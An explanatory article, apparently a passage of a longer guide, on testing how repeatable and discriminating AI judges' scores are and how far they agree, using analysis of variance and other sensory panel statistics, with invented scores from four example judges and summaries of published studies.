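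A developer can have both advantages, because a model can repeat the whole task in every order. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to interpret invented psychotherapy cases, choosing from a list of ten therapeutic approaches. They arranged the list in ten orders from a Williams square, and every model interpreted each case three times in each order. The models wrote interpretations rather than scores, but the same design would suit a judge that sees several items in one prompt.

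When each call contains a single item or pair, the order of the calls should not matter. Usami and colleagues checked this by rerunning one of their studies in a Williams sequence, and all 816 valid verdicts were unchanged. However, the order of two answers within a prompt can change the verdict. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average across the eight judges.

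### What counts as a replicate for a judge

Since a judge's replicates are new calls with nothing changed, comparing two scores that differ in any other way tests reproducibility.

| What differs between the two scores | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the call | Repeatability |
| The wording of the rubric or prompt | Reproducibility across prompts |
| The order of items or answers in the prompt | Reproducibility across orders |
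| The day or month | Reproducibility over time |
| The model or its version | Reproducibility across judges |

ISO allows sessions a few days apart to count as replicates if the conditions are otherwise the same, and says that the difference from short-term reproducibility is minor. A stricter rule is safer for AI judges, because a provider can change the model it serves under a given name overnight without telling anyone.

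Some experiments that look like replication contain no replicates in this sense. Ba and colleagues collected 30 judgments per item, from five judges under six conditions. The conditions combined two answer orders with three versions of the rubric, so no judgment repeated another. This is a good design for reproducibility. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model gave to each verdict, which partly makes up for the missing replicates because a probability near 50% identifies a borderline case from a single call.

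Reproducibility depends on what the developer changes. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), changing the labels on the texts or naming an author moved scores by less than two percentage points, while changing the rubric moved them much more. Changing the score format shifted the overall level of the scores but mostly preserved the ranking of the texts. Reproducibility also depends on the type of item. On the prompt-consistency index that Choi and colleagues use, where lower is better, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored between 0.03 and 0.29 on text but above 1.0 on every image task.

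### Caches, temperature zero and shared conversations

A cache stores a model's answers so that a program can reuse them instead of calling the model again. In a repeatability test, it can return the first score every time, which makes the judge look perfectly consistent. DSPy, a library for building programs on language models, and promptfoo, a testing tool, both have caching on by default. According to promptfoo's *Caching* guide, it stores each repeat separately, but running the same evaluation again within two weeks can replay the whole set, so a test of fresh repeats needs the cache switched off. Ragas, another evaluation library, lists "Same inputs always return same results" among the benefits of caching, but in a repeatability test this hides the variation the test is meant to measure. Prompt caching by the model's provider is harmless because it saves only the work of reading the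 prompt, and the model still generates a new answer.

Setting the temperature to zero hides close calls. The matching replicates are a fair result if the developer will also use the judge at zero, but they don't show how consistent the same judge would be at 0.7. The judge may also still give different answers at zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes this remaining variation mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and the batch size can slightly alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic.

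Some models do not let users adjust sampling settings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation, and Sonnet 5 no longer has sampling settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The simplest rule is to test a judge at the same settings it will use in practice.

For an AI judge, the closest equivalent to carry-over comes from scoring several items in the same conversation. If an earlier score for the same item is still visible, the judge can copy it. Even an irrelevant score can shift the result. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed this by adding a note to the prompt saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score, which they chose at random from below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of eight models scored the same texts lower with the note, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1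 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores for creative writing fell by 0.28 points on average. In a follow-up test on one model and task, a warning to ignore the note did not reduce the effect. The experiment used supposed earlier scores for the same text, so it is not direct evidence that scores for other texts in a long conversation have this effect. Starting a new conversation for each item keeps both kinds of score out of the judge's view.

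### What to record

Every score needs a record of the model identifier, the full prompt, the settings and the date. Many model names are aliases that point to different versions over time, so the *Caching* guide for Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends names that include a release date. Usami and colleagues also count the serving software and the program that extracts the score from the response as parts of the judge. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that eight stored outputs received an average of 0 out of 10 from one version of a judge, 8 from the next and 10 from the third, so those scores could not be pooled as if they came from one judge.

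The record should also show which replicates belong to the same session, because the statistical procedures in ASTM's 2017 *Standard Guide for Measuring and Tracking Performance of Assessors* depend on whether the replicates come from one session or several.

Developers should decide before the test how to handle answers that are not valid scores. In Usami and colleagues' study, one AI judge wrapped 211 of its 612 answers in formatting that their program did not accept. They kept these answers, counted them as invalid, and did not pass the judge. Retrying until each answer was valid would have made the judge look more dependable than it was.

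### Four judges and six passages

The following data are invented. Four judges each scored six short passages twice for vividness of imagery, on a scale from 0 to 10. The two scores came from separate calls on the same day, with nothing changed between them and no cache. A few readers had agreed beforehand that some passages were more vivid than others, but they did not give scores.

| Passage | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
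|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 7, 7 | 8, 8 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 0, 1 | 7, 7 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 7, 7 | 6, 6 |
| 4 | 6, 7 | 3, 4 | 7, 7 | 7, 6 |
| 5 | 8, 7 | 5, 4 | 7, 7 | 4, 4 |
| 6 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 | 8, 7 | 5, 6 |

Judge C gave the same score twice for five of the six passages, while judge A did so for only two. The developer would need to do some calculation to tell whether this is a reason to trust judge C more.

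## Measuring repeatability and discrimination together

Choosing on repeatability alone, the developer would mistakenly keep judge C. Sensory laboratories avoid this mistake by comparing the scatter in an assessor's repeated scores with the differences the assessor finds between products. The comparison needs only a table of replicated scores and some arithmetic.

### An analysis of variance for each judge

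Analysis of variance splits the variation in a set of scores by source. Sipos and colleagues give a one-way analysis, run separately for each assessor, as the way to measure both repeatability and discrimination. A one-way analysis groups the scores by a single factor, here the passage. A judge that scores several attributes needs one analysis for each.

Suppose a judge scores n items r times each. Write x_ij for the score of item i in replicate j, x̄_i for the judge's average for that item, and x̄ for its average over everything. Then

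MSE = Σ_i Σ_j (x_ij − x̄_i)² / [n(r − 1)]

MS_items = r · Σ_i (x̄_i − x̄)² / (n − 1)

F = MS_items / MSE

The mean square error (MSE) measures how far the replicates scatter around the judge's own average for each item. With two replicates, it equals half the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over the items. Judge A's scores differ by one point on four passages and match on the other two, so its MSE is (4 × 0.5) / 6, or 0.33. The square root, 0.58, estimates the standard deviation of the judge's repeated scores and is easier to interpret because it is in points on the scale.

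MS_items measures how much the judge's scores differ between items. Judge A's averages run from 2.5 for passage 1 to 9 for passage 6, and their squared distances from the judge's overall mean of 5.67 add up to 30.33. Multiplying by the two replicates and dividing by five gives 12.13. F is therefore 12.13 / 0.33, or 36.4.

If a judge's scores had nothing to do with the passages, both mean squares would estimate the same scatter and F would be close to 1. With six passages scored twice each, F would exceed 4.39 by chance only 5% of the time, so 4.39 is the usual pass mark. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce an F at least as large as the one observed.

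| Judge | MSE | Root of MSE, in points | MS_items | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.58 | 12.13 | 36.4 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 10.95 | 43.8 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.50 | 5.48 | 21.9 | 0.0009 |

Judge C has by far the smallest error, but its scores don't distinguish the passages. It gave every passage a 7 in both calls, except for a single 8 for passage 6, and that one-point difference adds exactly as much to the error as to the variation between items. The other three judges' scores are less repeatable, but they clearly tell the passages apart.

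Judge B scores every passage lower than judge A does but still has the higher F. Its lower scores don't reduce F because a constant difference in level cancels out of both mean squares. Judge D also passes, although it gives its highest average score to passage 1, which judges A and B both put last. A large F shows only that a judge's differences between items are repeatable, and those differences may still be wrong.

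The F-test assumes that the scatter is roughly normal and about equal for every item. Whole-number scores near the end of a scale can violate this assumption. The ITU's listener test avoids the problem by shuffling labels to find its pass mark, and a developer can do the same with F because the ITU's discrimination score is the same kind of ratio.

F also depends on which items are in the test. On passages 3 and 4 alone, judge A's F would be 9. With only two items, the critical value is 18.5, so judge A would fail. F values are therefore comparable only between judges that scored the same items.

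### The plot of error against p-value

Panel software often plots the two results on one graph. Compusense's *Descriptive Analysis Workbook p vs MSE (Attribute)* describes a version with a separate plot for each attribute, showing the p-value on the horizontal axis, the mean square error on the vertical axis, and one symbol per assessor. PanelCheck, an open-source program from the Norwegian food research institute Nofima, plots the same two quantities. *Analysing sensory panel performance in a proficiency test using the PanelCheck software* (2010) applied the program to a proficiency test, which compares panels from several laboratories.

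A good assessor sits in the lower left corner of the plot, with a small error and a small p-value. Judges A, B and D all lie against the left edge, with errors of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.25. Judge C has the smallest error of the four and would look best on that measure alone, but its p-value of 0.49 puts it almost halfway across the plot, so it fails on discrimination.

An assessor high on the left is noisy but still finds differences large enough to stand out from the noise, so more replicates would help. An assessor high on the right is noisy and finds no reliable differences. An assessor low on the right is harder to interpret, because the assessor may be insensitive or the products may really be alike. If everyone else is on the left, as here, insensitivity is more likely.

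Compusense's *Descriptive Analysis Workbook Panelist Mean Scores* lists each panelist's F and p-value next to a simpler figure, the gap between the panelist's highest and lowest product averages. For the four judges, those gaps are 6.5, 6, 0.5 and 4.5 points. The gap ignores replicate error, so it cannot replace F, but it quickly shows when a judge is like C, whose product averages barely differ.

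The plot suits panels, which score a handful of products. An AI judge might score 500 stories twice, and then any F above about 1.16 is significant at the 5% level. Almost every judge would sit against the left edge, including some that are nearly useless. For large tests the intraclass correlation is more informative. It estimates the share of the variance in a single score that comes from stable differences between items, and for this design it follows directly from F:

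ICC = (F − 1) / (F + r − 1)

The intraclass correlation is .95 for judge A, .96 for B, 0 for C and .91 for D. A judge that barely passed the test with 500 stories would have an intraclass correlation of only about .07.

### How closely people repeat themselves

The best-known figures for human tasters come from wine competitions. For *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Robert Hodgson tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about one judge in ten kept all three scores within a single medal group. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance for every panel and found that the awards depended solely on the wine in only about half of them.

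These people were experts, but they were rating overall quality and had many wines to get through. Their task was more like that of an AI judge asked for a single "quality" score than that of a descriptive panel.

The two-point limit in Maraval and colleagues' qualifying test gives a rough standard of repeatability for trained assessors. If a scorer's replicates have a standard deviation of s, two of them will differ by more than about 2.8s only 5% of the time. An assessor with a standard deviation of 0.7 points would stay within the limit on about 95% of products. Judge A, at 0.58, would meet this standard, and so would judge C, since the limit doesn't test discrimination. The limit is a pass mark that a panel leader will accept, not a measured average, so it may be looser than what good panels achieve.

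Part of a human assessor's replicate error comes from the samples. Sipos and colleagues mention the uneven salting of French fries and the position of baked goods on the tray, either of which can make two servings of one product taste different. They also list fatigue, health and motivation among the causes of poor performance. A text is identical every time a developer sends it, so an AI judge's replicate error comes entirely from the judge and the system that runs it, which makes the error easier to interpret than a panel's.

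For most AI tasks, nobody knows how consistently people would repeat their own scores. *Rating Roulette* notes that existing benchmarks contain no repeat ratings by the same person, even though they use human ratings as the standard for judging models. It recommends collecting repeat ratings because they would indicate how much consistency to reasonably expect from a judge.

### What repeated runs of AI judges show

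*Rating Roulette* ran each of three open models three times and computed Krippendorff's alpha across the runs, treating each run as a separate rater. The benchmarks included SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, and MT-Bench, where it picks the better of two chatbot conversations or calls a tie.

| Judge model | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
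|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | .326 | .265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | .628 | .507 |
| Qwen3 32B | .788 | .563 |

None of these reaches .8, a common threshold for good agreement. In a third benchmark, the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The DeepSeek and Qwen judges repeated their scores well for coherence and consistency, but all three judges did badly on fluency. A judge's repeatability therefore depends on the attribute, as an assessor's does.

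Alpha corrects for matches expected by chance. Judge C's replicates match for 83% of passages, but eleven of its twelve scores are 7s, so two of those scores drawn at random would also match 83% of the time. Its alpha is exactly 0, while those of judges A, B and D are .94, .95 and .90. Like the intraclass correlation, alpha combines repeatability and discrimination in one number, so a low alpha can mean either that the judge is noisy or that it gives the items similar scores, and the MT-Bench figures do not show which is the case.

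Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each judgment many more times. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair, at a temperature of 1. Yagubyan's flip rate, the share of trials that differ from the judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%.

Few of the questions had a flip rate near that average. The rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of them and 23.6% on the other 15. The highest rate was 56%, not far from what picking at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would produce. Coding, writing and reasoning questions were the least stable.

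The flip rates reflect answer order as well as replicate error. Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers in each trial, so a judge that favors whichever answer comes first will flip even if it would always give the same verdict in a fixed order. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first position, but that result is itself questionable because GPT-4o-mini was always judging one of its own answers.

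The same study includes proper replicates, with each answer scored 50 separate times on a scale from 1 to 10. Their standard deviation was about 0.60, almost the same as judge A's. Yet Yagubyan attributes only 55% of the variance to differences between questions, and reports intraclass correlations of .58 and .77 for the study's two judges, compared with .95 for judge A.

The difference comes from the items. The invented passages range from flat to vivid, while Yagubyan deliberately paired strong answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A scatter of 0.6 points matters little when the averages span six points, but it matters a great deal when nearly everything scores above 9. A developer comparing two good models would realistically face the second situation. Yagubyan fairly calls it a stress test, and the same judges would look better on a more varied set without having improved.

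Yagubyan also asks how many trials a majority vote needs to match the verdict of all 50. One trial matches 86.6% of the time, and it takes eleven to reach 95%. For the less stable questions, even 50 trials were not always enough. The paper calls the mismatches "incorrect outcomes", which goes too far, since the 50-trial verdict is only the judge's own majority answer. DLG's *Expert report 02/2020* (2020), from the German Agricultural Society, warns sensory laboratories against the same confusion between precision, which is matching one's own results, and trueness. Yagubyan's paper also compares the judges' 86% consistency with themselves to the 81% agreement among human raters on MT-Bench. This comparison has a similar flaw, because the first figure measures repeatability and the second measures agreement between different people.

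The closest real case to judge C is an experiment in Kim (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*. Kim studied a model that converts pictures of tables into web-page code and then revises its output seven times. A judge built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored each version from 0 to 100. The task is less a matter of taste than story writing because it has right answers, but those answers let Kim measure how much the versions really differed.

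Kim had the judge score each of 312 outputs three times at a temperature of zero. All three scores matched for 214 outputs, or 68.6%. The highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 2.6 points out of 100, which is excellent repeatability by the standards of a tasting panel.

But the judge used little of its scale. In the main experiment, about 80% of its scores on one dataset of financial tables were 95 or above, and 3,806 scores took only twelve different values. When two versions of a table differed, the judge gave them the same score 49% of the time, and it still did so 42% of the time when one was clearly more accurate. When score differences are this small, a scatter of two or three points is enough to change the ranking. Kim used Kendall's W, on which 1 is perfect agreement, to measure how well the three scorings agreed on the ranking of each table's eight versions. The average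 was .36, and three random rankings would average about .33.

That last comparison is a little unfair to the judge. The model often returned its previous output unchanged, so a typical table had only three or four distinct versions among its eight, and nobody could rank identical copies consistently. The copies are still useful as hidden duplicates. Kim's counts of tied pairs imply that the judge gave two identical outputs different scores about one time in six.

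Kim also tried a stricter prompt, telling the judge that earlier scores had clustered too high and that it should use the full range. This evidently did not help the judge discriminate. The number of different values rose from 12 to 20, but the share of scores at 95 or above also rose, from 80% to 89%, and the share of ties hardly changed.

A judge that compares pairs can contradict itself even without replicates, by preferring story A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar looked for such cycles in four judges' comparisons of news summaries. The average rate of cycles was low, between 0.8% and 4.1%, but between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one, depending on the judge. Gupta and Kumar also calculated how wide a range of scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, was needed to include the correct score at a guaranteed rate. The range averaged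 about three of the five scores for relevance and nearly all five for fluency, so the judge's fluency score ruled out almost nothing.

These studies mostly used small or older models, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their rates should not be applied to a current judge. Current models may well do better, since the newest model in *Rating Roulette* was the most repeatable on two of the three benchmarks. A developer can easily run the test on a current judge to find out.

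### What temperature zero removes

Most of this replicate error comes from sampling. If a judge gives score k with probability p(k), the variance of its replicates is

Var = Σ_k p(k) · (k − μ)², where μ = Σ_k k · p(k)

A story with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6 has an expected score of 6.6 and a variance of 0.24, or a standard deviation of about half a point. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces the variance only to 0.23, and at zero the variance disappears. If the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score, scores can vary further, because an early difference in wording can lead it to another conclusion.

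Setting the temperature to zero hides a judge's uncertainty without removing it. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call this "fixed randomness" in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*. They had three small open models choose the best of five answers, 100 times per question, and measured consistency with a coefficient called omega, where 1 means perfect consistency. Omega was 1 for every judge on every benchmark at a temperature of zero, because the outputs were identical, but between .42 and .80 at all the other temperatures.

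Omega did not rise steadily as the temperature fell, either. For a Llama 3 judge on one set of questions, it was .63 at a temperature of 1, .53 at 0.25, and 1 at zero. The model was the same each time, so the jump from .53 to 1 reflects the temperature setting rather than any improvement in the judge.

Accuracy gives another reason to doubt that setting the temperature to zero fixes anything. *Rating Roulette* compared the judges' verdicts on factual consistency with human labels, with sampling on and off. Turning sampling off lowered average accuracy for all three models, by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. The paper concludes that this hurts performance, but the drops are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that perfect repeatability brought no gain in accuracy.

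Setting the temperature to zero can also make a judge less sensitive. Suppose two stories each have a 55% chance of a 7, but the first otherwise gets a 6 and the second an 8. At a temperature of zero, both get a 7 every time. Averaging repeated calls at a temperature of 1 would separate them, because their expected scores are 6.55 and 7.45.

The analysis of variance also fails when every replicate matches, because F is calculated by dividing by the mean square error, which is then zero. Suppose judge C, run at a temperature of zero, scored six passages twice and both times gave the same five a 7 and the sixth an 8. Its discrimination would be infinite on paper, even though it tied five of the six passages.

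In practice, some scatter often remains at temperature zero. Yagubyan's flip rates at that setting were 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though the order of the answers presumably still contributed. *MÖVE* had GPT-4o-mini score the same items ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and the standard deviation for a typical item was around 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim's mismatches also occurred at temperature zero. Kim suspected that they arose because two different services ran the model, but could not confirm it.

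A developer can find out which items are borderline for a judge at temperature zero by looking at the probabilities behind the scores, if the provider supplies them, or by making small changes to the prompt. When Yagubyan tested two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating either prompt alone at temperature zero would not have revealed those changes.

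### Coefficients that describe the items

Some reliability statistics need no replicates at all, which makes them tempting when a judge has scored everything only once. They measure internal consistency, meaning how far the parts of a test rise and fall together. For checklists with yes-or-no answers, the usual one is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) · [1 − Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) / σ²]

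K is the number of lines on the checklist, p_j is the share of answers that get a "yes" on line j, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. If answers that satisfy one line tend to satisfy the others, the totals spread out and the coefficient approaches 1.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested an AI judge on answers for which the correct verdicts were known. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each including a random selection from a checklist of ten points, and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark which points were present. On the 180 answers for which the judge gave usable output, 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was .5223 on the judge's verdicts and .5231 on the correct ones.

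A marker who never made a mistake would also have scored .52, which is poor by the usual conventions and might lead a developer to reject the judge. The coefficient is low because Zhu put the points into the answers more or less independently, so the presence of one is a poor predictor of another. The average correlation between lines was .098, and putting that into the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 10 gives .52 without any information about who did the marking.

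Zhu then simulated answer sets with more or less variation in quality while holding the judge's error rate at 4.7%, and KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68. In another pair of simulations, a judge with 10% errors and a judge with 20% errors got almost the same coefficient (.451 and .457) because the second judge marked a more varied set of answers.

The near-perfect match in the real data was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's actual rates would have lowered KR-20 to about .47, but Haiku's errors clustered within certain questions and answers, which made the verdicts look more consistent and brought the figure back to .52. Zhu claims that nobody can tell from the coefficient's value how much is due to the judge, not that errors never affect it. The judge has no replicates and nothing to compare it with, so its mistakes can't be separated from the differences between answers and between lines.

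The error rates were more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was lenient. A developer could look for the checklist lines where it was most lenient. Calculating these rates requires correct labels for at least a sample of the answers.

Sensory researchers use Cronbach's alpha, the general form of KR-20. *How to measure consumer's inconsistency in sensory testing?* (Sipos, Ágoston and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an accepted check on panels that ranks panelists by their consensus with the rest. The coefficient is better justified here than with a checklist, because assessors take the place of the checklist lines and their disagreements lower the result. It still depends on how much the products differ, so a panel that tastes four similar lagers will look less consistent than the same panel tasting a lager, a stout and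 a wheat beer.

Any ratio of item variation to error, including F and the intraclass correlation, has the same weakness. Zhu criticizes Choi and colleagues on this ground. Choi's group varies the prompt, which gives information about the judge, but regards a model as basically unfit for judging if its reliability is under .7, even though that ratio also depends on how varied the scored samples are. The remedy is to report the spread of the items and the replicate error in points alongside any such ratio. A developer who has replicates can report both, which is the main advantage of analysis of variance over a coefficient calculated from a single run.

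### Reading the two properties jointly

Two simple counts help catch a judge like C before any analysis. The first column of percentages below is the share of passage pairs that received the same score within a run, averaged over the two runs. The second is the share of all twelve scores that match the judge's most common score.

| Judge | Replicate error, in points | F | Pairs of passages tied | Scores on the commonest value |
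|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 36.4 | 7% | 17% |
| B | 0.50 | 43.8 | 7% | 25% |
| C | 0.29 | 1.0 | 83% | 92% |
| D | 0.50 | 21.9 | 13% | 33% |

The rule is to give a judge no credit for a small replicate error until the same scores have separated items that are known to differ. A developer can apply it in this order:

1. Count the ties and the share of scores on the commonest value. There is no general limit for either, since a coarse scale or a uniform set of items produces ties honestly, but figures far above those for human scores of the same items suggest score collapse.
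2. Check that F exceeds its critical value and, with more than a few dozen items, that the intraclass correlation is also well above zero. If every replicate matches, F is not usable and the developer needs reworded prompts or score probabilities instead.
3. Compare the replicate error with the smallest difference that matters. Two single scores from judge A have to be about 1.6 points apart (2.8 × 0.58) before the gap is larger than its usual scatter. If the developer needs finer distinctions, each item needs several calls.

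A low tie rate is not enough to approve a judge. When Kim had a GPT-5.4 nano judge rescore some of the tables, it gave tied scores to only 6% of the differing pairs, compared with 49% for the Gemini judge, but its rankings still had no positive relation to the tables' accuracy.

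## Agreement: separating severity, scale use and real disagreement

Judges A, B and D all passed the discrimination test, but B is much harsher than A, and D ranks the passages differently from both. Developers tend to summarize such differences in a single coefficient, which mixes faults that need different fixes.

### What one coefficient hides

One judge can be harsher than another (severity), spread the same items over more of the scale (scale use), or order them differently (disagreement). A Pearson correlation responds only to disagreement, because adding a constant to one judge's scores, or stretching them, leaves it unchanged. Weighted kappa, a common coefficient in essay scoring, responds to all three. In the usual version, which penalizes the gap between two scores by its square, it works out as

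κ = 2·s_AB / [s_A² + s_B² + (ā − b̄)²]

Here s_AB is the covariance of the two judges' scores, s_A² and s_B² are their variances, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Severity enlarges the last term, a difference in scale use makes the variances large relative to the covariance, and disagreement shrinks the covariance. These are the results for the invented judges' average scores:

| Compared with judge A | Difference in average | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
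|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B | −2.9 | .998 | .53 |
| Judge C | +1.4 | .66 | .08 |
| Judge D | −0.1 | −.29 | −.26 |

The kappa between A and B is .53 mostly because B scores lower, and adding 2.9 points to each of B's scores would raise it to .996. A developer who saw only the .53 might wrongly conclude that A and B have different ideas of vividness. Adding a constant to D's scores would not improve D's agreement with A, because their averages already match. Correlations alone would make B look perfect and C respectable, although B is far harsher than A and C barely distinguishes the passages.

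### A model with a term for each fault

Sensory statisticians separate these faults with analysis of variance. The usual starting point is a two-way model, which describes the score that assessor i gives to product j in replicate k:

y_ijk = μ + a_i + ν_j + c_ij + ε_ijk

The overall average is μ. The assessor's severity, a_i, is how far the assessor's average lies above or below μ. Similarly, ν_j is how far the product's average lies above or below μ. The interaction, c_ij, is how much higher or lower the assessor scores the product than expected from μ, a_i and ν_j, and ε_ijk is replicate error.

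Severity matters little when a laboratory only wants to compare products. *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives* describes a significant assessor effect as undesirable but usual, and notes that subtracting each assessor's average removes it. The interaction is harder to interpret. Suppose a panel's average bitterness scores for three lagers are 4, 5 and 7, and one assessor scores them 2, 4 and 8. This assessor agrees with the panel on the order and relative spacing of the lagers, but the two-way model still shows an interaction because the assessor's scores are twice as spread out.

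Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard (2015), in *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data*, proposed the mixed assessor model, which splits the interaction in two:

y_ijk = μ + a_i + ν_j + β_i·x_j + d_ij + ε_ijk

The new quantity x_j is the panel's average for product j minus the overall average. For each assessor, the analyst fits a straight line relating the assessor's scores to the panel's. The assessor's scale use is β_i, which describes the line's slope. The disagreement, d_ij, is the variation not explained by the line, apart from replicate error. For the assessor in the lager example, the line fits perfectly, so d_ij is zero.

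Papers report the slope in two ways. In the equation above, ν_j already includes the panel's differences between products, so β_i measures only how much an assessor's differences depart from the panel's. The β_i therefore average zero, and an assessor who uses the scale exactly as the panel does has a β_i of 0. Other papers report the whole slope, 1 + β_i, which is 1 for the same assessor. Sipos and colleagues print the equation above but interpret its slope using the convention centered on 1. A value above 1 then means a wider range than the panel's, a value between 0 and 1 means a narrower range, and a negative value suggests that the assessor has misunderstood the scale. The slopes below are all centered on 1.

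### Eight assessors and twelve televisions

*The Multiplicative Mixed Model with the mumm R Package* (Pødenphant, Kristensen and Brockhoff, 2018) applies a closely related model to a sensory panel's ratings of Bang & Olufsen televisions. Eight assessors scored 12 products, which were combinations of three television sets and four pictures. Each assessor scored every product twice, giving 192 scores per attribute. The main example uses the attribute "cutting", which is how much of the picture the edge of the screen cuts off.

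The assessors differed widely in severity, with about six points between the harshest and most lenient assessors' averages. They also differed in how much of the scale they used. The panel's averages for the 12 products covered 4.5 points, but assessor 7, with a slope of 1.85, spread the same products over about 8.4 points, and assessor 4, with a slope of 0.39, used only 1.8.

Very little disagreement remained. Pødenphant and colleagues tested each term by removing it from the model and measuring how much worse the model fitted. Removing the slopes made the fit much worse (p = .0000003), but removing the disagreement term made almost no difference (p = .45). The estimated standard deviation of the disagreement was 0.24 points, compared with 1.21 for replicate error. They conclude that scale use can explain the whole interaction. A little real disagreement could have gone undetected with two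 noisy replicates, but probably not much.

The assessors already agreed on what "cutting" means, but they needed practice with the ends of the scale. A panel leader with only the two-way model might have seen the interaction and called the panel together to argue over the word's meaning instead.

### Finding differences and measuring them

Scale use also affects what the panel can conclude about the products. The two-way model tests for product differences by comparing the variation between products with the interaction, so assessors who merely spread their scores differently make the products look less distinct. The mixed assessor model makes the comparison with disagreement alone:

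F = MS_products / MS_disagreement

For the televisions' sharpness of movement, F rose only slightly, from 3.74 to 3.86. Brockhoff and colleagues' analysis of 8,619 attributes from 369 sensory data sets gives a better idea of how much the mixed assessor model usually helps. Scale use differed significantly for 45.3% of the attributes. Product differences were significant for 66.1% of the attributes under the mixed assessor model, compared with 60.3% under the traditional analysis. Simulations and real data in *The Mixed Assessor Model and the multiplicative mixed model* (2018) also showed greater power when assessors differed in scale use.

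However, in 72.6% of cases Brockhoff and colleagues got wider confidence limits for the size of the differences. This makes sense, because assessors can agree that one product is stronger than another without agreeing on how many points the difference is worth. With I assessors and K replicates, Pødenphant and colleagues give the variance of the estimated difference between two products as

σ_b²·(ν_1 − ν_2)² / I + 2σ_d² / I + 2σ² / (K·I)

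where σ_b, σ_d and σ are the standard deviations of the slopes, the disagreement and the replicate error. The first term grows with the difference itself. For the two televisions furthest apart on cutting, it accounts for about three quarters of the variance. Extra replicates would not reduce it, but more assessors would, and so would training the existing ones to use the same range.

### The MAM-CAP table

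A laboratory that scores 20 attributes with 12 assessors would have 240 each of slopes, residuals and replicate errors to look through. Peltier, Brockhoff and colleagues (2014), in *The MAM-CAP table*, designed a table that condenses these to show discrimination, agreement, repeatability and scale use together. Its name combines the initials of the mixed assessor model with those of an older system, Control of Assessor Performances.

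Each row covers one attribute. One part of the row shows whether the panel as a whole told the products apart, whether its members differed significantly in scale use or repeatability, and how much real disagreement remained. The other part has a cell for each assessor, with symbols and colors that mark those responsible for any problem. The panel leader can see from this which assessor to retrain, on which attribute, and for what problem.

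*Investigating the Sensory, Nutritional, and Volatile Properties of Two Local Sweet Cherry Cultivars* gives an example of such a table. A plus sign marks an assessor who tells the products apart and agrees with the panel, a minus sign marks one who tells them apart but disagrees, and an equals sign marks one who does not tell them apart. Assessor 6 got a minus for bitterness, meaning the assessor could tell the products apart on bitterness but found a different pattern from everyone else.

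For the panel as a whole, a good row has a small p-value for the products and a large one for disagreement. *Classification of Bee Pollen and Prediction of Sensory and Colorimetric Attributes* uses .05 as the cutoff for both. This cutoff is convenient but lenient on disagreement, because a panel with few products and noisy replicates can easily get a large p-value even when its members disagree.

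Sipos and colleagues list other weaknesses. The table compares an assessor's repeatability only with that of the rest of the panel, so it does not flag a panel whose members are all equally erratic. A panel can also discriminate as a whole even when no single assessor does, because the test for the panel uses more data. Sipos and colleagues recommend the older table, which has no slopes, when there are only one or two products or when scores are missing.

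### Should scale differences be trained away?

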